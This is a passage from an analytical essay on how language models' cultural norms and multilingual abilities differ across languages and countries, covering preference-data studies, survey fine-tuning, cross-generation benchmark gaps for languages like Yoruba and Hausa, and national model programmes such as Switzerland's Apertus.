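Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that hiring raters in more countries isn't enough to widen the norms in a model if the raters see the usual draft answers. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday chatbot prompt, participants picked their favourite of four answers. The answers varied along known dimensions of values, including the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, and the team placed 21 models on the same axes.

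People within every country differed widely, and their average was near the middle. Nearly all of the models' English answers fell on the secular and self-expression side, but only 41% of people's preferences lay as far in that direction. The models leaned less that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

When a model independently writes sets of four drafts, on average only 15% of the sets contain at least one draft that leans traditional. If 1,000 raters in Kano each saw one set of drafts about parenthood, about 150 could choose a traditional reply, and the rest would pick among versions of the same modern one. In the resulting data, people in Kano would appear to have no strong preference.

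Zhang, Milli and colleagues addressed this with a one-sentence instruction asking the model to write four responses representing diverse values. The share of sets containing a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share containing one that reflected survival values rose from 30% to 53%. They then tuned two Llama models towards each end of the two axes. Models tuned on independent drafts, even drafts from 21 different models, beat the originals only about as often as expected by chance. Models tuned on deliberately varied drafts from a single model won around 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, the experiment shows that models can learn the values, but not whether people like the outcome.

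This agrees with what Bhatia and colleagues found in UltraFeedback. It also means that the American and British majority among NVIDIA's general raters may be a smaller obstacle than how similar the drafts they judged were to each other.

The team used the varied drafts to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Languages other than English account for 66% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset preserves their disagreements. It was expensive to collect because the team paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and it includes nobody from Africa.

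### Gains from small amounts of local data

Much smaller datasets can have an effect. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 cultural questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, and 31,700 answers. Native speakers scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it suited their culture. The researchers used DPO to train four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the best and worst answers. The training sets had 1,513 questions in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese.

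Average scores rose for every model in every language, by 0.01 to 1.10 points. All 12 scores on the questions about social norms also rose, by up to 0.83 points. The largest gain in average score was in Chinese, where Llama 3.1 8B rose 29%, from 3.78 to 4.88.

Guo and colleagues conclude that models with a better grasp of a culture gain more from such training, a pattern of cumulative advantage. Their scores don't support this very well. Qwen 2.5 7B, by far the best of the four in Chinese, gained 0.33 points, but Llama, a weaker model, gained more and narrowed the gap between them from 3.5 points to 2.7. Mistral 7B does fit the conclusion, since it was the weakest and gained only 0.08 points.

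Part of the gain may have little to do with culture. In Arabic, Llama scored 3.88 after training on about 2,000 translated comparisons from UltraFeedback and 3.87 after training on the Arabic part of CARE. In Chinese, though, CARE did clearly better than the translated data for most of the models. The "native preferences" also come from very few people. Two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers curated the questions and rated the answers, and the researchers recruited nine others to check a sample. Using so few people keeps the cost down, but two people can't represent the Arab world's views on customs such as how to treat a guest.

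In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used the larger Community Alignment dataset to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of its five countries. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they repeated DPO with machine-written explanations, based on theories of personality, values and morality, of why someone might prefer a reply. They then described people's backgrounds to each model and compared its answers with surveys and other data from its country. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The last column shows CultureLLM, a model other researchers tuned on survey answers.

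| Country | Llama before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | DPO with explanations | CultureLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.522 | 0.655 | 0.683 | 0.726 | 0.480 |
| India | 0.490 | 0.620 | 0.653 | 0.738 | 0.452 |
| Brazil | 0.468 | 0.558 | 0.588 | 0.618 | 0.415 |
| France | 0.491 | 0.580 | 0.613 | 0.647 | 0.457 |
| Italy | 0.487 | 0.563 | 0.590 | 0.703 | 0.436 |

The final versions beat the best untuned model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 8.59% on average. In every country, supervised fine-tuning improved performance more than ordinary DPO did, as expected from Bhatia and colleagues' results.

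The gains were unequal, however. Fine-tuning raised the American score by 0.133 and the Indian score by 0.130, but raised the other three by only 0.076 to 0.090. By the end, India had overtaken the United States, and Brazil's gap with the United States had doubled from 0.054 to 0.108. Dey and colleagues translated all the data into English, which may have affected some countries' scores more than others. Like Ziaei's test, this one measures something closer to ability than to norms, because each model had information about whose answers to give.

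### Matching the average and losing the range

CultureLLM scored below the untuned Llama 3.1 in all five countries. The two models differ in more than the survey data used to tune CultureLLM, so that data may not explain the lower scores. But other experiments also found problems with tuning on surveys.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six released assistants on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, with 20 respondents from each. They then described other respondents to the models and had the models answer 31 of the survey's questions as those people would. Agreement with the respondents' real answers rose in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but the range of answers narrowed sharply.

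| Measure | People | Models before tuning | Models after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between respondents from different countries (0 to 100) | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Different options chosen per question | 3.6 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 50% | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% |

The "after" column includes versions trained without the American and Australian respondents. The collapse also occurred in these versions, so an excess of Western data does not explain it.

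Simple arithmetic shows how agreement can improve while the range disappears. On the question about children, where 76% of Nigerians agreed, a model that says "agree" for every Nigerian is right 76% of the time. A model that says it for a random 76% and something else for the rest is right at most

0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24 = 64%

of the time, though it reproduces Nigerian opinion far better. A developer who judges models by such a score will select the one that leaves out the minority.

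The fine-tuning objective doesn't require a model to answer "agree" every time, because the model minimises its average loss by giving "agree" a probability of 76%. But anyone who records only the most likely answer will see "agree" 100% of the time. The tuned models also didn't always choose the majority's answer. On trust in people of other nationalities, 54% of people chose "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang suspect that fine-tuning squeezes cultural information into a narrow part of the network, but say they have not proved it.

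Ziaei found a similar loss of range, with Nigeria losing the most. Zhang, Xu and Zhang report that agreement fell in every model family for one Nigerian profile, dropping from 51.5 to 37.6 in one Qwen model. This is one profile of many, but it shows that the average can rise while the model gets worse for some people. Zhang, Xu and Zhang tested only supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning may behave differently.

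Correcting a model for one country can also make it worse for another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to answer as 63 types of people in the United States, China and Slovakia, rating how important God is in life from 1 to 10. They measured how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to reproduce the human ones, as a share of the greatest possible distance. Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, did worst on Americans. For men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education, it answered 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of the real men chose 10.

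The researchers fine-tuned Bielik on 1,180 survey answers from the five American groups it matched worst, leaving out every question about religion. Training took under 14 minutes on one GPU. The average error for those groups fell by 16.8%, and all five improved. But the largest errors were now for groups of elderly Chinese people, whom the model had matched better before. The training had probably pushed the model's answers about God upwards, closer to those of American believers and further from those in China, where over half of respondents chose 1, the lowest score. The training data also contained only each group's most common answer, which trains a model not to give the answers that other members of the group chose.

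This study relies on one test question, and Slovaks stood in for Poles, whom the survey's latest wave didn't cover. Bladon and Bent found that assistants tend to side with their makers' countries in disputes, but a model can do so without sharing the beliefs of people there. Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B and Chinese respondents had the worst match of any model and country in the test. The model mostly answered 7 or 8, while the Chinese average was 2.8.

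### Are norms cheaper to change than ability?

On these figures, a lead in norms seems to take much less training to reverse than a lead in ability. Training on a few hundred questions with ratings raised scores on Arab social norms, and 15 minutes of training changed which groups Bielik misjudged most. By contrast, teaching a model a language takes a vast amount of text.

The Japanese results in CARE test this directly, because Guo and colleagues compared their small dataset with a more expensive alternative, the Swallow models. Other developers made these by giving Llama, Gemma and Mistral further pretraining and instruction tuning in Japanese. The table shows scores out of 10, averaged over all the Japanese culture questions.

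| Model | Original | With CARE only | Swallow version | Swallow plus CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

The more extensive training raised scores far more than CARE alone did, including on the 30 questions about social norms, where it added between 1.2 and 3.0 points and CARE alone added at most 0.33. These questions have better and worse answers, so they test knowledge of Japanese norms, which is a kind of ability. If a model doesn't know a custom, training on 757 questions about other things can't teach it to respect that custom.

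Norms are therefore easy to change mainly where the model can already express the alternative but doesn't offer it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' one-sentence instruction worked because the model could already write traditional replies. Training on a few thousand comparisons between draft replies could probably stop an assistant from treating parenthood as a purely private matter by default, provided the drafts include the other view.

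It is harder to change a model's norms for one group without affecting others. Bielik's errors moved to elderly Chinese people because the same parameters served everybody. Dey and colleagues avoided this by building a separate model for each country, but someone has to pay for each one. None of these experiments produced a survey-tuned model that kept the full range of opinion in a country, and none tested answers in Hausa or any other African language. The user in Kano needs a model that both writes Hausa well and follows suitable norms.

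Changes that take little training are also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on WildChat reset the smaller Llama 3's stance on immigration within the first tenth of a training run. A later run on similar data could presumably erase whatever raters in Kano had taught a model.

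## Gaps across model generations and the feedback from use

If a language's lead in one generation of models causes it to gain more in the next, the gaps between languages should grow, or at least persist, as companies replace their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough scores by language to check this. The scores are for finished assistants, so they combine the effects of pretraining and post-training.

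### A gap that grew before it shrank

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes results on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, in English and five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 80.3% right in English and 26.1% in Hausa, which is about what guessing among four options would give. The gap grew with GPT-4, then shrank sharply with GPT-4o. Even the cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English and 58.5% in Hausa, a gap of 35 points compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo's 54. But in Northern Sotho, a South African language, the gap with English widened from 53 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 57 for GPT-4o mini.

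Someone who had only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to go on would have seen the English lead grow, just as cumulative advantage predicts. But the same pattern can appear without any feedback. Suppose that every language follows the same S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then fast, then slow again near the top:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here t measures progress, and Hausa is always two units behind English. The scores in the table are invented.

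| Progress in English (t) | English | Hausa | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 38 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 10 |

The gap more than quadruples and then returns to 10 points, although Hausa's progress stays the same distance behind English throughout. A gap that widens early is therefore weak evidence of cumulative advantage, and one that narrows late is weak evidence that a language is catching up. Using several scales helps, as does measuring how long a language takes to reach a score that English had earlier.

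By GPT-5, the changes from one OpenAI model to the next had become small. *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, from the language-industry news site Slator, compares GPT-5-thinking with OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 on translated exam questions. The newer model did slightly worse in French, German, Spanish, Italian and Arabic, and slightly better in eight languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba.

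### Claude models from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* allows a longer comparison. It reports models' scores on exam questions that professionals translated from English into 14 languages, with each score given as a percentage of the same model's English score. Anthropic later added the 4.5 models, and the newest table covers the 5.5 models and Claude Fable 5.2.

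| Model | Spanish | French | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 97.1% | 95.8% | 87.1% | 76.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 3.5 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 80.1% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.4% | 95.7% | 92.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
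| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

The newest table uses a different set of translations, Global-MMLU, but this probably matters little because Sonnet 4.5 had similar results relative to English on both. Its Yoruba score was 79.7% of its English score on the older set and 78.6% on Global-MMLU, and the two Swahili figures are also within a point of each other. A bigger problem is that the newest models were run at maximum reasoning effort. Anthropic reports in its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that this setting raised the model's Global-MMLU score by about 7 points compared with no reasoning. Some of the recent narrowing may come from longer reasoning rather than better ability in the languages.

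Hindi and Bengali gained on English earlier than Swahili and Yoruba did. Between Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Hindi closed 69% of its gap with English and Bengali 67%, while Swahili closed 45% and Yoruba 42%. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Yoruba and Swahili closed more of their remaining gaps (68% and 65%) than Hindi and Bengali did (55% and 39%). The delay is even clearer in the cheaper Haiku models. Between Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Hindi closed 62% of its gap and Yoruba only 12%, but Yoruba closed 73% by Haiku 5.5.

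This fits the earlier argument that languages in the middle may gain most, because training has little to build on in a language where the model never succeeds. It also fits the S-shaped curve, if the weakest languages reach the steep part last. Neither explanation requires the leading language to gain from its lead.

### Does the ceiling explain the narrowing?

Scores given as percentages of the English score don't show how close English is to the maximum. An older version of Anthropic's *Multilingual Support* documentation gives actual scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the Sonnet 4.6 system card gives them for two later models. The last three columns compare English with Yoruba.

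| Model | English | Swahili | Yoruba | Difference in points | Ratio of scores | Ratio of error rates, Yoruba to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.1% | 75.6% | 58.5% | 31.6 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1% | 84.3% | 73.2% | 19.9 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 12.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The gap narrowed on all three scales, but English scores had little room left to rise. In Anthropic's February comparison, five models from three companies scored between 92.9% and 94.4% in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that by September the model averaged 94.0% over all 42 languages. That is roughly what the five models scored in English in February. Other multilingual tests also leave little room for improvement. Vals AI, a testing company, has archived its results for 250 school maths problems in ten languages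 because high scores were making it hard to tell models apart.

The ceiling cannot explain all of the narrowing. If Sonnet 4.6 had answered every English question correctly, its gap between English and Yoruba would have been 19.7 points, still well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31.6. Most of the narrowing came from Yoruba's 22-point gain.

The ratio of error rates is less trustworthy. If 5% of the questions have a wrong answer key, the best possible score is 95%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made 7.4 times as many avoidable errors in Yoruba as in English, Sonnet 4.5 made 11 times as many and Sonnet 4.6 made 7 times as many. These ratios show no clear trend. Whether reliability in Yoruba has caught up with English depends on how many of the remaining English errors are due to flaws in the test.

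The delay between languages is easier to estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.1% in English in 2024. Claude Opus 5.5's Yoruba score is 96.3% of its English score, so if it scores around 94% in English, it scores 90% or 91% in Yoruba. Yoruba speakers in 2026 therefore got roughly the performance that English speakers had about two years earlier. The delay was already shorter at the start for better-resourced languages. The blog post *Checking in on multilingual large language models* notes that GPT-4 did better in nearly every language tested than GPT-3.5 had in English.

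A two-year delay on exam questions may matter little to someone who wants help with homework, but it could matter a great deal on harder work, where AI improves a lot in two years. Anthropic's system cards break down exam scores by language, but not scores on long office tasks or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The gap between English and other languages could be growing on those tasks and questions without showing up in the tables above.

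### Different companies, different gaps

The February comparison also includes models from Google and OpenAI. It groups 12 languages as low-resource, nine of them African.

| Model | English | High-resource average | Low-resource average | Hausa | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4% | 92.9% | 89.4% | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1% | 91.5% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9% | 92.2% | 85.5% | 85.0% | 80.8% |
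| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9% | 91.0% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1% | 91.1% | 81.3% | 78.8% | 77.9% |

The models' English scores differ by at most 1.5 points, but the gap between English and the low-resource average ranges from 5.0 points for Gemini to 11.8 for Sonnet 4.5, so a model's English score evidently doesn't determine how far behind its other languages will be. Some of the variation may come from how much the models reason, since Gemini used a median of 1,078 reasoning tokens on English questions and GPT-5.2 Pro used 127. But GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher than both of the newer Claude models in Hausa and Igbo while reasoning less than either.

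Independent results agree for the languages with more text. On Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, a shorter version of the exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 93.2% across all languages. The best score of any listed model was 95% in English and 94% in both Chinese and Hindi.

### Averages, translated exams and missing languages

Average performance can improve while one language gets worse. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the average gap with English fell from 5.4 points to 4.4, and Hausa gained 5.3 points, but Igbo lost 1.2 points and replaced Yoruba as the language furthest behind. A loss this small might be noise, but a general claim that Claude had improved in low-resource languages would not have been true of Igbo on this test.

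Sofia Olofsson, who works on AI governance at the United Nations, argues in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (2026) that companies treat adding languages and raising scores as inclusion. She says the people who speak those languages have little say over how companies collect the data or what counts as a working system. She cites SAHARA, a 2025 test of 517 African languages on 16 tasks, which found a pronounced gap between English and most of those languages, including Hausa and Wolof.

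SAHARA is a single test from 2025, so it can show that a gap is large but not whether it is growing, and it doesn't contradict the narrowing in Yoruba. It does show how selective the favourable evidence is. The low-resource group in the February comparison has nine African languages, all with millions of speakers and enough translators to produce a long exam. Hundreds of other languages could be at the flat beginning of the curve, where models improve in English but not in those languages.

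Translation is another reason for doubt, because an exam translated into Yoruba still covers what an English-language exam board chose to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two alternatives. INCLUDE takes questions from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages, and MILU tests knowledge grounded in Indian culture in English and ten Indian languages. On MILU, Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8% in Hindi and 91.7% in English, and its average gap across the ten languages was 2.3 points, down from 2.8 for Sonnet 4.5. The small gap for Indian languages therefore does not seem to be a product of translation. Finding out whether the same is true of Hausa or Igbo would require a test written in Nigeria.

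All of these exams are multiple-choice, so a model can do well without writing a good sentence in the language. Not everyone uses the best model, either. In Yoruba, Fable 5.2 gets 98.5% of the English score, but the cheaper Haiku 5.5 gets 87.0%, about the same as Sonnet 4.6 in February. In Spanish, the two models differ by less than two points. If people in poorer countries use cheap or free models more often, the gap they experience is wider than the gap in flagship scores.

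Safety may also lag behind exam scores. Olofsson describes a 2026 test in which refusal rates for harmful requests were less than half as high in some West African languages as in English. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.6 found almost no variation between languages, with harmless responses to between 99.1% and 99.8% of harmful requests, but they covered only English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Hindi. The two results are compatible, since the tests covered different languages and probably different models.

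### Do norms follow ability?

As a model gets better at a language, its answers might also move closer to the opinions of people who speak it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English. It compared Google's Gemma models at sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three successive OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o).

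The researchers told the model to imagine surveying random people about a topic and to write down their replies, rather than asking for its own opinion. The language of the prompt was the only hint about where those people lived. Another model sorted the replies into for and against. The researchers then checked whether the topics with the most support in the replies also had the most support in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

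Gemma models with better language scores matched people's values more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this relationship was negative or too weak to detect in every language except English. For example, as OpenAI's models improved at Danish, they did not reliably match Danes' values more closely.

Self-consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers were when it got the same topics again, was a better predictor than language ability. Repeated samples of people from one country correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, and the models were less consistent. This complicates the Gemma result, because a model whose answers are partly random can match a population better simply by becoming less random. The OpenAI comparison has only three models. All four languages in the study have plenty of text, so it provides little evidence about Hausa.

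Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested newer models on 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey. They used seven languages in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and English in Kenya. For each question they calculated

movement towards local opinion = distance of the model's plain English answer from local people's answers − distance of its new answer from those answers

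Distances run from 0 to 1, and the English answers were on average about 0.31 to 0.37 away from those of local people. A positive result means the new prompt brought the model's answers closer to local people's.

| Model | Question in the local language | User's country stated | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 |
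| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.034 |

Asking in the local language changed the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average, but hardly brought them closer to local opinion overall. The contrast with ability is especially clear for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its average scores in both the high- and mid-resource language groups, which include Arabic, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, were within 3 points of its English score, yet asking in the local language moved its answers very slightly away from the opinions of that language's speakers.

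The answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini were much closer to local opinion when the prompt asked them to predict what a local person would say, so the models evidently contain more information about local opinion than their ordinary answers reflect. But no single answer can match a divided population. If half the people choose one end of a 0-to-1 scale and half choose the other, every possible answer is 0.5 away on average. Gemini also gave usable answers to only 79% to 86% of the questions, depending on the prompt.

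Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should adapt its values to the user's language. A woman in Cairo might reasonably expect the same answer in Arabic and English. Many Nigerians write in English, so their language gives the model no clue that they are in Nigeria. The study covers only one generation of models, so it can't show whether earlier ones were closer to local opinion or further from it. But if a model's norms closely followed its ability in a language, models this good at Hindi and Arabic should have moved towards Indian and Arab opinion when they switched language.

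### Training on what users write

The last part of the argument for cumulative advantage is that a language with more users gives the company more to train on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms part of this by stating that the training data include information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats this for GPT-5.2.

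OpenAI also describes a more immediate form of feedback. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT used a router to decide whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each message. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. If few people write in Hausa, the router gets few signals about which Hausa questions need the slower model. It could then send those questions to the fast model more often, even if both models were equally good at Hausa. OpenAI doesn't report whether this happened.

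Anthropic's description of the data for Claude Opus 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It doesn't mention users' conversations, though a list this general doesn't rule them out.

When conversations become training data, they reproduce the language mix of the people who had them, as happened with the shared ChatGPT conversations in Tülu 2's data. The training experiments suggest that data in a language usually helps that language most. It is therefore plausible that more use in a language leads to a larger improvement in later models, but this evidence does not establish that it has happened. The system cards don't establish it either, because they give no breakdown of user data by language.

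A direct test would need something like the funding line in the Dutch grant study, which separated nearly equal applicants by luck. For example, a government might block an assistant for a year in the only country where people speak a certain language. If that language then gained less in the next model than similar languages did, and the developer had not changed its spending on any of them, lost use would be a likely reason. Comparing popular languages with unpopular ones wouldn't be enough, because popular languages also tend to have more web text and richer speakers.

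The trends in the Claude scores limit how strong the feedback can be. Yoruba almost certainly has far fewer users than Spanish, but its gap with English shrank by more than two thirds between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A dominant feedback loop would have prevented that, but a weaker one may still exist and be outweighed by other forces.

A company's own decisions are one such force. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that performance losses were concentrated in African languages and that it had "an active research effort underway" to improve performance in low-resource languages. Yoruba scores were already rising by then and kept rising in later models, but the company hasn't shown how much this research contributed to the gains.

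Strong models can also make it cheaper to produce training data for languages that models handle less well. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) used Claude to generate synthetic translations and trained a conventional translation system on them. For Yoruba-English translation, that system matched or beat strong systems including Google Translate. This kind of feedback can narrow the gaps, because progress made mostly with English text makes it cheaper to improve models in other languages.

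Norms may not be corrected in the same way. A 16-point gap in Igbo exam scores is an obvious target for engineers, and hardly anyone would object to closing it. But if users' ratings gradually pull a model towards the tastes of its largest group of users, engineers have no answer key to detect the change with, and people would disagree about whether the company should reverse it.

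## Regional and national model programmes

Governments can support their languages without waiting for foreign companies to decide that they are worth the cost. Several have paid for their own language models, or for data to improve other developers' models. Whether a region can break a cycle of cumulative advantage depends on what these programmes have achieved and how much they still rely on the leading companies.

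The programmes differ in how much of the training they control. Switzerland's Apertus and India's Sarvam AI, a company supported by the government's IndiaAI Mission, have pretrained models from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION further trains base models from foreign companies, as does Latam-GPT, led by Chile's national AI centre. France's compar:IA collects people's judgments of existing models and trains none of its own.

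### Apertus and the general models

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre CSCS released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. The developers used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if they did so after the text was first collected.

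*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments written partly by people who built Apertus and SEA-LION, reports that the larger Apertus model took about 6 million GPU hours. Meta used about 7 million to pretrain Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters. Switzerland, a country of some nine million people, therefore used nearly as many GPU hours as Meta did for a model of that size.

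In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining and replaced most of the post-training. They compared the new version with general models, and none of the models used a separate reasoning stage when answering.

| Test (percentage correct) | Apertus 1.5 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Apertus behind Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in English | 76.5 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 14.0 |
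| Global-MMLU, exam questions in many languages | 66.5 | 77.7 | 83.0 | 84.7 | 18.2 |
| BLEnD, everyday life in many cultures | 69.8 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 80.1 | 10.3 |
| SwitzerlandQA, knowledge of Switzerland | 69.8 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 8.0 |

American and Chinese models did better than Apertus, the Swiss model, even on a test of Swiss knowledge that the Apertus team made, and two of them have less than half as many parameters as Apertus. Apertus came closest to these models on Swiss questions, so the programme's focus may have helped, but not enough to make up for the model's general weakness.

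The smaller Apertus model does better by comparison. It scored 64.6% on Swiss questions, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B (60.2%) and behind Qwen 3.5 9B (67.9%). Xu and colleagues say that Qwen's 13-point lead on English knowledge shrinks to two or three points on multilingual and cultural tests. The median lead across their 12 tests is in that range, but the average is about six points, and the lead on Global-MMLU is 15.

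Since Apertus used nearly as much computing power as Llama 3.3, the difference probably lies in data and experience. The team's legal standards account for some of the difference. Hernández-Cano and colleagues fine-tuned an early version of the 8B model on a popular American dataset, with and without the examples whose licences they considered too restrictive. Leaving those examples out lowered the score on English exam questions from 53.8% to 39.1%, but the score on Swiss questions fell only from 59.0% to 57.9%.

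### Post-training a Swiss model

Xu and colleagues published test scores after each stage of post-training, so Apertus is one of the few regional models where the effect of the later stages is visible. The table compares the models after supervised fine-tuning with the released versions, which also went through reinforcement learning and preference tuning. INCLUDE is the collection of regional exams that Anthropic also uses.

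| Test | 8B, fine-tuned | 8B, released | Change | 70B, fine-tuned | 70B, released | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.8 | 70.6 | +4.8 | 75.1 | 77.2 | +2.1 |
| Global-MMLU | 55.8 | 59.3 | +3.5 | 64.0 | 66.6 | +2.6 |
| INCLUDE | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0.0 | 60.4 | 61.6 | +1.2 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 65.7 | 64.6 | −1.1 | 68.5 | 69.8 | +1.3 |

In the smaller 8B model, the later stages improved answers to American exam questions, both in English and in translation, but did not improve regional knowledge. In the larger 70B model, the gains were more even. The same 70B model scored 77.2% on MMLU in this set of runs and 76.5% in the other, so changes of about a point could be noise. The 8B result still suggests that a regional programme can widen the gap between general and local knowledge in its own model if it trains mostly on general questions.

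The first Apertus had about 4.2 million fine-tuning examples. Nearly 299,000 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, training on WildChat quickly made Llama more neutral on immigration. The Apertus team deleted examples that mentioned names such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so that the model would not misstate who made it. Opinions in answers from the American companies' models may still remain in the data.

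For preference tuning, the team wanted the model to answer contested questions according to Swiss values. It wrote a charter of 11 articles, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus and multilingualism, and asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each one. On average, 97% of those who gave a non-neutral answer agreed. But the articles include giving clear and accurate responses, treating people with courtesy and preventing harm, which most people anywhere would probably support. The survey shows that Swiss residents accept the charter, but not that its values are distinctively Swiss.

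AI models, rather than the residents, judged all the replies used in training. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used the charter to score replies to about 73,000 prompts on contested subjects. It had also classified prompts as contested or not, matching human volunteers' judgments 73% of the time. A reward model built on Meta's Llama scored replies to the other 381,000 prompts. The replies came from Llama and Qwen models and from Apertus itself.

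Apertus 1.5 relied on Qwen again. In the 8B model's preference tuning, a Qwen judge chose between replies on helpfulness alone, and the model's score for following the charter rose from 34.3 to 56.8. A separate stage then used Qwen's written comments on how well each reply followed the charter, which raised the score to 66.7. The helpfulness stage therefore raised the score by more than twice as many points as the charter stage. Much of the charter seems to describe how a good assistant would ordinarily behave.

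In the charter stage, Apertus could criticise its own replies instead of relying on Qwen, the foreign judge. It followed the charter better after self-criticism than after Qwen's comments, but its maths got about 3% worse, so the Apertus team chose Qwen. The team released the 70B model without this stage because of a technical fault whose cause it found only later.

The small Qwen assistant's preference for China in Bladon and Bent's test is a reason to check whether the Qwen judge's verdicts reflect foreign views. The judge's Chinese origin doesn't prove that they do, especially when it is given a Swiss text. One way to check would be to have Swiss residents rate a few hundred of the contested replies and compare their choices with the judge's.

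### SEA-LION's move to foreign base models

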